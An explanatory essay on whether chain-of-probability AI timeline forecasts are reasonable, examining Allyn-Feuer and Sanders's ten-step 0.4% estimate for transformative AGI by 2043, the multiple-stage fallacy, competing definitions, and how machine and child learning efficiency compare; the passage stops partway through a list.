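# Are AI timeline forecasts reasonable when they rest on a chain of assumptions about learning speed and cost?

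## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast reasonable

An AI timeline forecast is either a probability distribution over the year in which a defined level of AI will arrive or a single probability that it will arrive by a stated year. Most such forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters have no past arrivals from which to estimate a probability, so many break the question into parts. They ask whether researchers will find the algorithms, whether machines will learn quickly enough, and whether running them will become cheap enough, then combine the answers.

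*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes such a forecast by multiplying ten probabilities, arriving at 0.4%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and neither doubted that AGI is possible. They wrote for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The gap comes partly from the method and partly from what each side meant by AGI.

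### Terms from computing and probability

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes two ways to get a computer to do a task. A programmer can write out every step, which works well for searching a database but badly for telling a dog from a cat. Or an engineer can train a neural network, a program whose many internal settings start out random. During training, the engineer feeds the network a million photographs, each labeled with the right answer, and after each one the settings shift slightly towards values that would have produced that answer. Inference is the computation done each time somebody gives the finished network a new photograph. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. If training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent, spending on inference overtakes spending on training after ten billion answers.

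The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s needs 1,000 seconds for a job of 10^18 FLOP. Because the numbers in this field are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A price that falls from $2,500 an hour to $25 has fallen by two orders of magnitude. If an estimate could be off by four orders of magnitude in either direction, the top of its range is 100 million times the bottom.

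A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose a town has a 60% chance of winning a grant for a bridge and, if it wins, a 50% chance of opening the bridge by 2030. The chance that it wins the grant and opens the bridge by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Suppose also that without the grant a private lender might fund the bridge, which leaves a 5% chance that it opens by 2030. Then the overall chance that the bridge opens by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%.

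Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is to multiply the 60% by the overall 32% instead of the conditional 50%, which gives 19% as the chance of both the grant and the bridge. The second is to stop at 30% and forget the lender. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn against both errors, using unconditional probabilities in place of conditional ones and neglecting parallel paths, and say they made neither.

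### What would count as arrival

The foundation that ran the contest had its own, looser term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this left a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

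- It can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It can do, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
- It can itself be the technology that drives the change, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

He meant the term to be mostly less restrictive than AGI. An AI that sped up a few sciences enormously could qualify even if it were useless at most jobs.

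In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encountered the definition pictured too small a change, perhaps because of loose talk about a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than those that followed the Black Death and both world wars. The chart shows the scale of the change but does not specify what values of these measures, in which year, would show that it had happened. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar complaint about the comparison with the industrial revolution. Usage of "transformative AI" has also drifted. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the phrase to mean AI that does every economically valuable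 task better than people do, a far higher bar than Karnofsky's.

For the contest, Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked for the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043. By AGI it meant something like AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly every task of economic or strategic value, "at roughly human cost or less". This is stricter than Karnofsky's detailed definition because it covers "nearly all" tasks rather than a majority of jobs or wages, and because it requires training to be fast and affordable. The judges were an anonymous panel of the foundation's employees. Their range of 10% to 45% runs from the lowest panelist's estimate to the highest, so it reflects disagreement within one organisation, not a margin of error around a shared estimate.

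*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are not among them. This is weak evidence against their argument, because the judges scored each essay on how much it changed or clarified their thinking, and Schukraft allowed that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

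Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the contest's target transformative AGI and interpret it strictly. The systems must exist and be working on a large scale by 2043. They replace "roughly human cost" with $25 an hour, which must cover inference, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of training costs. They deliberately set the figure high, above the 90th percentile of what people now earn from work, so that their argument would not depend on a minor dispute about wages.

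Even so, many major advances would not count as transformative AGI. Vehicles that automate all driving jobs would not be enough on their own, nor would language models that read and write as well as people. AGIs as intelligent as humans, which advise governments and write well-cited papers, would not count if they needed outsized computing resources. Robots able to do most manual work would not count if they cost more than low-wage workers, and neither would a clear trend towards cheap AGI if cheap AGI itself had not arrived by 2043. Some of these advances might well meet Karnofsky's definition, since an expensive artificial scientist could set off an industrial revolution without being cheap enough to wait tables. The two authors can therefore consistently give transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043 and still expect astonishing advances by then, as they do. They also think transformative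 AGI is rather likely by 2100.

They inferred the requirement for large-scale use. The contest's wording covers what AI *can* be trained to do and at what price, and does not mention adoption. They argued from the foundation's stated motive, the danger that AI might pose to humanity's survival. If that danger comes from AI doing economic work in bulk, then AI must be in large-scale use. That is a fair reading, but a reader who takes the definition literally could drop or soften the requirement that industry build chips and power plants on a vast scale by 2043, which would raise the product of the probabilities. So the panel's range and the 0.4% may not be estimates of quite the same event.

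*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that an economic definition of AGI combines a claim about what a system can do with a claim about the economics of using it. If the definition includes a cost limit, the same program could qualify as AGI at $20 an hour but not at $200. Such a limit is appropriate in a forecast about jobs, but we can then infer little from a low probability of *cheap* AGI about when machines will be able to do the work at all.

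*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it begins to affect society measurably. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after adoption. That lag is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take, because software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

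Forecast dates depend heavily on the target. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers' median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues define the nearer target in two ways, as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. This shows how easily the definition can change, even in a study that devotes a chapter to the target.

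The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses another definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it needs no robot body and may cost up to five times as much as a person. A system that replaced a $25-an-hour clerk for $100 an hour could meet this definition but would fail Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 2050 date is the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, on the condition that AGI comes before 2100.

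### Chains and quantity models

A chain forecast starts from a list of events that are each necessary for the outcome and together sufficient for it. The forecaster gives every event a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

P(outcome) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Three steps at 60%, 50% and 50% give a combined probability of 15%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend the method partly because intuition tends to underrate how much many requirements together lower the odds. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, give 11%. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", so the choice of steps needs as much defence as the probabilities assigned to them.

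In a quantity model, the forecaster estimates how much computation the target requires, how much is available now and how fast the supply grows, then calculates when the supply will meet the requirement. Suppose the target requires a training run of 10^30 FLOP, while the largest run so far used 10^27 and the size of the largest run grows tenfold every two years. The largest run must then grow a thousandfold, which takes six years. If the requirement could lie anywhere from 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP, the wait is between two and fourteen years, and the probability of arrival by a given year is the probability that the requirement is no larger than the supply in that year. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report based on the size of the human brain, uses this method, as do the current models of the AI Futures Project. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)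 estimate the effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms) at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In a quantity model, better algorithms can make up for slow chips, but in a chain, where each step has either happened by the deadline or not, the forecaster has to build that compensation into the conditional probabilities by hand. Quantity models can still overlook other obstacles. Karnofsky notes that Bio Anchors treats computing power as the bottleneck, when arranging for a machine to practise the hardest tasks a huge number of times may prove prohibitively difficult.

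### Coherence, support and calibration

People who call a forecast unreasonable may mean that it is incoherent, because its probabilities break the rules of probability or contradict each other. For example, anyone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance must give AGI by 2040 at least as much, because whatever has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. Critics may instead mean that the forecast's inputs aren't supported by any price record, experiment or series of comparable cases.

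A forecast can be coherent and have almost no support. Suppose someone reads one excited press release and assigns a 90% chance to having the algorithms by 2035, 90% to fast learning given the algorithms, and 90% to low cost given both. He multiplies these correctly and gets 73%, but his only evidence is the press release. A more pessimistic reader who knew just as little could assign 10% to each step and get 0.1%, which would be equally coherent.

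Good evidence does not guarantee coherence either. A research group might interview specialists and settle on a 50% chance that the algorithms will exist by 2040, then use forty years of price records to derive a 60% chance that machines will do human work for under $25 an hour by the same year. But machines cannot do the work without the algorithms, so the chance of cheap machine labour cannot exceed 50%. The group left out a condition, since the price records support 60% only if the algorithms exist. With that condition included, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

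If a forecaster is calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen, so a single event can hardly test calibration. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and neither outcome by 2036 would show that he was wrong. A forecast of 0.4% is even harder to test, because only about one in 250 such events would happen if the forecaster were calibrated.

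Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore offer their records on other questions. Sanders finished 15th among roughly 10,000 sign-ups, most of them inactive, in a technology forecasting tournament. Allyn-Feuer warned in print in January 2020 that the new coronavirus might kill tens of millions. He picked his own examples and admits that some of his other predictions went less well. Sarma and colleagues caution that calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

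In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, as did Todd himself, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to be wary of forecasts that depend on slow progress in capabilities. But they cover only one 18-month period, and measures of AI progress tend to rise together, so many misses may be little more evidence than one. We also can't infer from faster progress in capabilities how soon robots will become cheap or factories will be built.

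If the panel and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant the same event, the outcome in 2043 will also test their forecasts, though the arrival of transformative AGI would separate them far more than its absence. If it has arrived, the panelist at 45% will have given that outcome more than a hundred times the probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If it has not, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6%, less than twice the panelist's 55%.

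## How ten conditions multiply to 0.4%

The 0.4% is the product of ten conditional probabilities. Multiplying them follows the chain rule of probability, so anyone who accepts the ten probabilities, and agrees that transformative AGI by 2043 requires these ten events and nothing more, must also accept the product. The table lists the events in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's order, with a running product added.

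| Event, by 2043 | Probability given the events above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Inference falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.06% |
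| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the five technical and industrial steps multiply to 1.06%, and those of the five conditions for avoiding derailment multiply to 38%. Even if avoiding every derailment were certain, the forecast would rise only to about 1%. The condition on inference cost lowers the forecast most. Its 16% probability divides the total by about six, while the five derailment conditions together divide it by less than three.

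The ten numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. For the 60% on algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reviewed four tasks that researchers had failed to master after years of work: walking, driving, radiology and simulating a worm. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them, yet after a decade the OpenWorm project still had no simulated worm that could crawl or eat. The 40% rests on how many years of practice human skills take, and the 16% on an estimate of the brain's computing power. The 46% reflects uncertainty about how much hardware AGI would need. If it needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, manufacturers could supply them easily, but supplying a billion would be nearly impossible.

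The derailment figures are the chances of avoiding a delay past 2043, not of avoiding the event altogether. For depressions, the two authors start from one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which suggests a 10% chance of another within twenty years. They assume half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay, which leaves a 5% chance of derailment. For pandemics, they allow a 5% chance of derailment from natural ones and 5% from engineered ones. The 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan, since an invasion, or the sanctions that followed, could shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

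The chain rule gives the same product whatever the order of the steps, provided the forecaster re-estimates the conditional probabilities to match. A footnote in the essay suggests, for example, that it might make more sense to estimate chip production assuming that nothing has derailed progress, rather than the other way round.

### What the number of steps does

The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which means that ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. The lowest estimate on the contest's panel, 10%, would require a geometric mean of 79%, and the highest, 45%, would require 92%. Someone who gives each of ten steps a 60% chance may not realize that this implies a forecast of 0.6%.

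Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own numbers and describe how hard it is to get a high result. Setting the algorithm step, the learning step and all five derailment steps to 100% gives 4.4%. Separately, setting the robot and chip production steps to 100% and raising the cost step from 16% to 80% gives 7%. To pass 10%, they had to double all five technical probabilities, capped at 100%, and rule out any delay by regulators or by AI, which gives 14%.

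The paper concludes that the panel should lower its range. But because it warns about frameworks with ten factors, it also asks, under the heading "Is our framework a trick?", whether readers should accept its own structure. If that structure is wrong, the difficulty of reaching 10% within it is not evidence about AI.

In principle, the number of steps doesn't affect the final probability. The essay's introduction counts seven events and its table lists ten, because the introduction combines regulation with AI-caused delay, and war with pandemics and depressions. The combined events have probabilities of 63% and 60%. The product is still 0.4%, though the average per step drops from 58% to 45%.

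Splitting a step can lower a forecast if the forecaster then estimates the pieces from scratch. Suppose he divides the 46% for chips and power into two steps, enough chips and then enough power given the chips. To be consistent, the new probabilities must multiply to 46%, as 68% and 68% do. If he instead gives each piece 60% because that feels about right, the combined probability falls to 36%, although he has learned nothing new about chips or power.

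### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, named the misuse of such lists the "multiple-stage fallacy". He describes three faults: forecasters fail to condition later stages on earlier ones, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities. Kaufman (2016) quotes his account in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and disputes part of it.

A small example shows how much it can matter to condition each step on the success of earlier ones. Suppose a forecast has five technical steps, and AI progress over the next twenty years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Taken alone, each step therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives about 3%. But success at the first step is strong evidence that progress is fast, which raises the chance of the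 second step to 82%. By the fourth step, the chance is about 90%. The correct probability that all five succeed is about 30%, nearly ten times the result of multiplying the standalone chances.

According to Yudkowsky, even people who know the rule find this error hard to avoid. Imagining that the early stages have succeeded changes their minds less than watching it happen would.

His leading example is a forecast by Nate Silver, editor of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver described "six stages of doom" between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, he gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, or 1.6% for all six. Morris (2016), in *Fortune*, gives the published figure as 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

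The sixth stage should have had better odds than 50%, because a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that something was wrong with the original reasons for doubting him. If the chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the product would have been about 10%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes Silver's similar conclusion that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

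It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the six stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver admitted his early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump. On this account, Silver's main mistake was to rely on his own judgement when polls were available. Even a 10% or 15% chance would have made Trump unlikely to win, so his victory alone cannot show which estimate was right.

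Overlooking other routes may matter more for AGI. Critics of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay noticed that its list has five steps for events that could delay AGI but none for events that could bring it forward. Governments might race each other to build it, or an AGI too expensive for ordinary work might make the scientific discoveries that lead to a cheap one. Suppose such events have a 3% chance of producing AGI by the deadline when it would otherwise be late. The forecast then becomes 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.03, or 3.4%, more than eight times the original. The 3% is only an illustration, but the original forecast is so small that even one overlooked route with a 1% chance of success would more than triple it.

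Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether early AI might speed up everything else and thought it unlikely. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered steam engines, yet British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and the rate of improvement did not jump when they began. These cases are a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion in growth, but they cannot show that the chance of a helpful acceleration is well below 1%, which is what a total of 0.4% requires.

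People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities causes the largest errors in long lists. If a parcel changes hands twenty times, a cautious person who gives each handover a 95% chance of success will conclude that only 36% of parcels arrive. If 99% actually arrive, each handover succeeds 99.95% of the time, and few people would give a figure that high for a single handover. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

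### What defenders say

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones. For instance, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also looked for other routes. The main one was to scan the brain and simulate it on a computer, and he put the chance of reviving the body itself at under 0.1%.

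He partly conceded one of the charges. His first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached a probability he had set in advance.

Kaufman also asked for more examples before anyone condemned the method. Yudkowsky had offered two, and only Silver's forecast had an outcome to compare with the estimate, so they could not show that the method usually gives answers that are too low. As an example of the method succeeding, Kaufman pointed to businesses, which routinely predict how many people will complete a series of steps ending in a purchase. They estimate the rate for each step and multiply, which works much better than guessing the overall rate. This is evidence for the method, but businesses can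 base their estimates on how many earlier customers completed each step, and there is no similar record of civilisations with AGI algorithms going on to build cheap robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's forecast and say that theirs is different. They chose steps that don't depend on any particular algorithm, and their only firm technical assumption is that the AGI will run on semiconductor chips. They also say that they conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps, and that this changed some estimates a good deal. In a world on the way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. So conditioning raised some of their probabilities and lowered others. Whether they conditioned far enough depends on how well the individual numbers fit together.

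As a further check, they applied the same framework to the year 2100. They raised the algorithm step to 85%, the cost step to 75%, robots to 90% and chip production to 99%, set the derailment steps between 90% and 98%, and dropped the learning step because there would be plenty of time for training. The result was 41%, so the framework can give a high number when its users think most steps are likely. That doesn't confirm the 2043 inputs, because the same two people chose both sets, and someone who didn't allow enough for earlier steps having succeeded in the 2043 estimate might well make the same mistake for 2100.

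Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer a different kind of defence in an appendix, "Why 0.4% may be less confident than it seems". They argue that an uncommitted forecast can start well below 50%, which makes 0.4% less extreme. If someone asks for the chance that a weighted twenty-sided die will land on 20, without saying how it is weighted, most people would start from 5%, one face in twenty, even though the question has only two answers. They think transformative AGI is more like the die than an even bet. They list twenty ways it might fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways it might arrive, which would suggest a starting point of 2 in 22, or 9%.

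The appendix also includes an objection to its own argument, which is that somebody could just as well list two failures and twenty successes and start from 91%. Successes are as easy to subdivide as failures, for example by year of arrival or by the company responsible. The die example shows that 50% is not automatically the modest answer and that a forecast of 20% also needs reasons. But it provides no evidence for 0.4%, which is less than a twentieth of even the 9% that the authors' list suggests.

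### Which steps are necessary

The product of the ten probabilities is the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary. Each step therefore has to be checked separately, and whether it is necessary depends on the outcome being forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this and tell readers who think a step is unnecessary to set its probability to 100%.

The paper's own target clearly requires the algorithm and cost steps. A machine cannot do nearly all valuable work without algorithms that make it able to, and the limit of $25 an hour is part of the paper's definition of transformative AGI. The target also requires the robot step, because a great deal of valuable work is physical. Critics have answered that an AI could hire people to do the physical work. That might give the AI enormous influence, but people would still be doing much of the valuable work, so the target would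 not be met.

The learning step is harder to defend. Critics objected that AI could transform the economy without learning faster than people do. A company can train a system once and then copy it, so even a slow learner could end up doing the work of millions of people. Whether slow learning would delay transformative AI past 2043 also depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they came in 2025, a machine that needed fifteen years of practice would be ready in 2040, but if they came in 2038, it would not be ready until 2053. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason the same way when they drop the step for 2100. Faster learning is therefore necessary in only some of the scenarios where researchers find the algorithms.

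Critics have also said that industry may not need to produce more chips than it already does if the algorithms turn out to be efficient. The step's wording, "We massively scale production", invites this objection, because a modest supply might be enough. But the 46% seems to be the probability that supply meets demand, which is a requirement by definition. The reasoning behind the figure includes cases in which AGI needs few wafers and manufacturing is easy. If so, the less computation these critics think AGI will need, the more they should usually raise the probability, but they should set it to 100% only if they are sure that supply will be sufficient.

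The derailment steps are necessary because a delay past 2043 counts as a miss. But their probabilities depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume it would arrive near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years is enough to miss the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment risks substantially. Someone who is more optimistic about the first five steps should therefore also be more optimistic about the last five, and changing only the first five would make the combined probability too low.

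Removing steps has a large effect on the result:

| Steps set to 100% | Product of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots | 0.7% |
| Faster learning; chips and power | 2.2% |
| Cost of inference; robots | 4.2% |
| Cost of inference; robots; chips and power | 9% |
| Faster learning; cost of inference; robots; chips and power | 23% |

These figures are rough because the later probabilities assumed the earlier steps. If cheap inference is removed from the list, for example, the estimate for regulation may need to change, since regulators might react differently to an AGI that costs $1,000 an hour. Still, the last two rows roughly describe a different event, in which the algorithms exist and nothing derails their use, but the AI may be expensive, scarce and without a body. Such an AI could still count as transformative under Karnofsky's looser definition. So someone could accept all of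 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers and still believe that AI has a 9% or even a 23% chance of transforming the world by 2043.

### Steps that early forecasts leave out

People who argue for early arrival can make the opposite mistake. Someone who argues that AI will soon do professional jobs because it already passes the exams is assuming that a machine that passes can then do the same things as a person who passes. They are also assuming that the machines will handle rare cases and cost less than the staff, and that employers and regulators will accept them. Leaving a step out of a forecast has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%, but it makes the assumption harder for readers to notice and challenge.

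The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made such a prediction in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found about 200 approved algorithms in use as tools, a worldwide shortage of radiologists and a growing number of job advertisements for them. Classifying images was only one of the requirements for replacing radiologists, who also recognise rare conditions after seeing a single example and discuss their findings with other doctors. Hospitals keep their data to themselves, so an algorithm that works in one may fail in another.

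They also collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023, and judged 27 too optimistic and four undecided. This tally is less damning than it looks, because eight of the predictions came from the head of Tesla and some of the 27 could count as correct if small taxi trials were enough. In 2023 one of the two authors was regularly riding in driverless taxis, and both said that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. So the record shows that people often set the date too early, but it does not suggest that the technology was impossible.

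A 2016 survey of AI researchers shows the effect of unstated steps. The researchers gave a later date for machines that can do AI research than for machines that can do all human tasks. Both dates cannot be right, because AI research is one of those tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the researchers knew the difficulties of their own job in detail and overlooked those of other jobs.

The remedy is to write down the steps and give each one a probability. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do most office work by 2030 because its scores on office tasks are rising quickly. He might give a 70% chance that the trend continues, a 70% chance that the scores then carry over to real offices, an 80% chance that the systems are cheap enough and a 60% chance that companies adopt them in time. Multiplied together, these come to 24%, even though he considers every step likely. Some early forecasts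 already state a condition of this kind. Lifland and colleagues, for example, make an exception for a deliberate slowdown.

The same test of necessity applies to sceptics of early forecasts, who can add steps that a forecast doesn't require. If the forecast is only that AI will be able to do office work, companies don't have to adopt it for the forecast to be right, and a sceptic who multiplies by 60% for adoption is estimating a different outcome. A measured trend may also include several steps already. If scores have risen for years because of better algorithms, more chips and more investment, the chance that the trend continues already allows for the risk that one of these runs short. Multiplying by a separate probability for each would then count the same risks twice.

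## How long a machine needs to learn what people learn

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that, once the algorithms exist, machines will learn human jobs quickly enough for transformative AGI by 2043. "Quickly" could mean with little experience, serial time, computation, or calendar time. Suppose a cook learns to make soufflés by baking 100 of them, one a day, at an hour each. Her experience is 100 soufflés. Her serial time, the total length of the steps that must happen in sequence, is 100 hours. Her computation is what her brain does in those hours. Her calendar time is 100 days, including the waits between soufflés.

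These quantities can change separately. If she baked two a day, she would halve the calendar time without changing anything else. Ten cooks who compared notes after every round might need far fewer than 100 hours, though they would probably ruin more soufflés between them. A faster brain would save little, since the oven takes up most of the hour.

### A child and a language model

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear two to seven million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for a college-aged person. Even seven million words a year would add up to only 140 million over twenty years, so the human figures are rough.

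The figures for machines are far larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the best of December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a program splits text into. Even at two tokens per word, V3's training text contains 74,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. A child who heard seven million words a year would need about a million years to hear that many.

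V3 could be trained in far less than a million years because its developers could process many stretches of text at once and combine the results into a single update of the model. Suppose each update covers 17 million tokens and takes five seconds. Then 14.8 trillion tokens require about 900,000 updates, which take around 50 days. The model therefore gets vastly more experience than the child in much less elapsed time.

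Computation is harder to compare. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter (internal setting) in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Over twenty years, that comes to at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 20,000 times as much as V3's training. But if the brain performs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the person used less computation than the model. So we can be confident that people need less experience than machines, but not that they need less computation.

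V3's developers saved a lot of calendar time because people had already written the text they trained it on. A company that wanted to train a machine on a job nobody had recorded would first have to collect examples, which could take much longer than the training run.

The ratio of 74,000 compares how much each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same skill. V3 can write programs and discuss organic chemistry, which few 13-year-olds can do. But the child has the advantage of hearing language in a rich setting, while the model sees only text, so *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns against equating tokens with the words people hear.

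### Learning from fewer examples

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. To study sample efficiency, Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which teams trained language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech. The best entries outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, in the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding. Many teams tried giving their models easy text before hard text, as parents do, but mostly gained little.

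The result shows that much of the gap in grammar comes from how developers train their models, and that a better method can close it. It doesn't show that 100 million words can replace trillions in general, since the tests covered little of what people use large models for. The competition also let models read the same text repeatedly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the size of the collection from cumulative exposure, the amount of text a model reads including repeats. The 2026 competition limits the collection to 100 million words and exposure to a billion. A model at those limits reads everything ten times, so it gets at least ten times the child's exposure.

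Grammar may also be easier for models to learn than meaning or knowledge of the world. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more of this speech, the models' grammar improved at an acceptable rate, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on artificial text. Results also varied a good deal between children's transcripts.

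*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports a difference that matters more for forecasts, which is that learning accelerated in children but not in the models tested. The researchers estimated how often children hear a word before they learn it by multiplying the number of words they hear per month, the age in months at which they learn the word, and the word's frequency. For example, a child who hears 500,000 words a month and learns a word at 20 months has heard it about 100 times if it makes up one in 100,000 of the words she hears. The researchers also trained 576 language models, varying the amount and source of the text, and tested how well they predicted several hundred words that young children learn. These models were tiny and trained on at most 24 million words each, so larger ones may behave differently.

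OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) found that larger models need significantly fewer examples to reach the same performance. Developers can therefore use more computation to reduce the amount of experience a model needs, which helps most when examples are scarce and chips are cheap.

### The case for decades of practice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask readers to imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, with nothing but films, sounds and tastes. They doubt that such a child could ever get up, walk away and go to college. People learn almost everything important by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, and they need 20 to 30 years of this before they can do complex skilled work. If the algorithms and chips arrived just before 2043 and machines then took 30 years to learn in the same way, artificial chemists and lawyers would be ready in about 2073.

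More computers would not shorten this learning time. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving its technique after each, any faster than a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that it could test a hundred ratios of egg to flour at once, but they picture a skill as a tree of smaller skills. Although a learner can work on many branches at the same time, the whole skill takes at least as long as the longest branch. They add that evolution has put great pressure on humans to grow up quickly, yet we still take far longer to mature than almost any other animal.

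They describe three ways around the problem:

- Engineers could build realistic simulations of jobs and let machines practise in them.
- They could record people at work, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train on the recordings.
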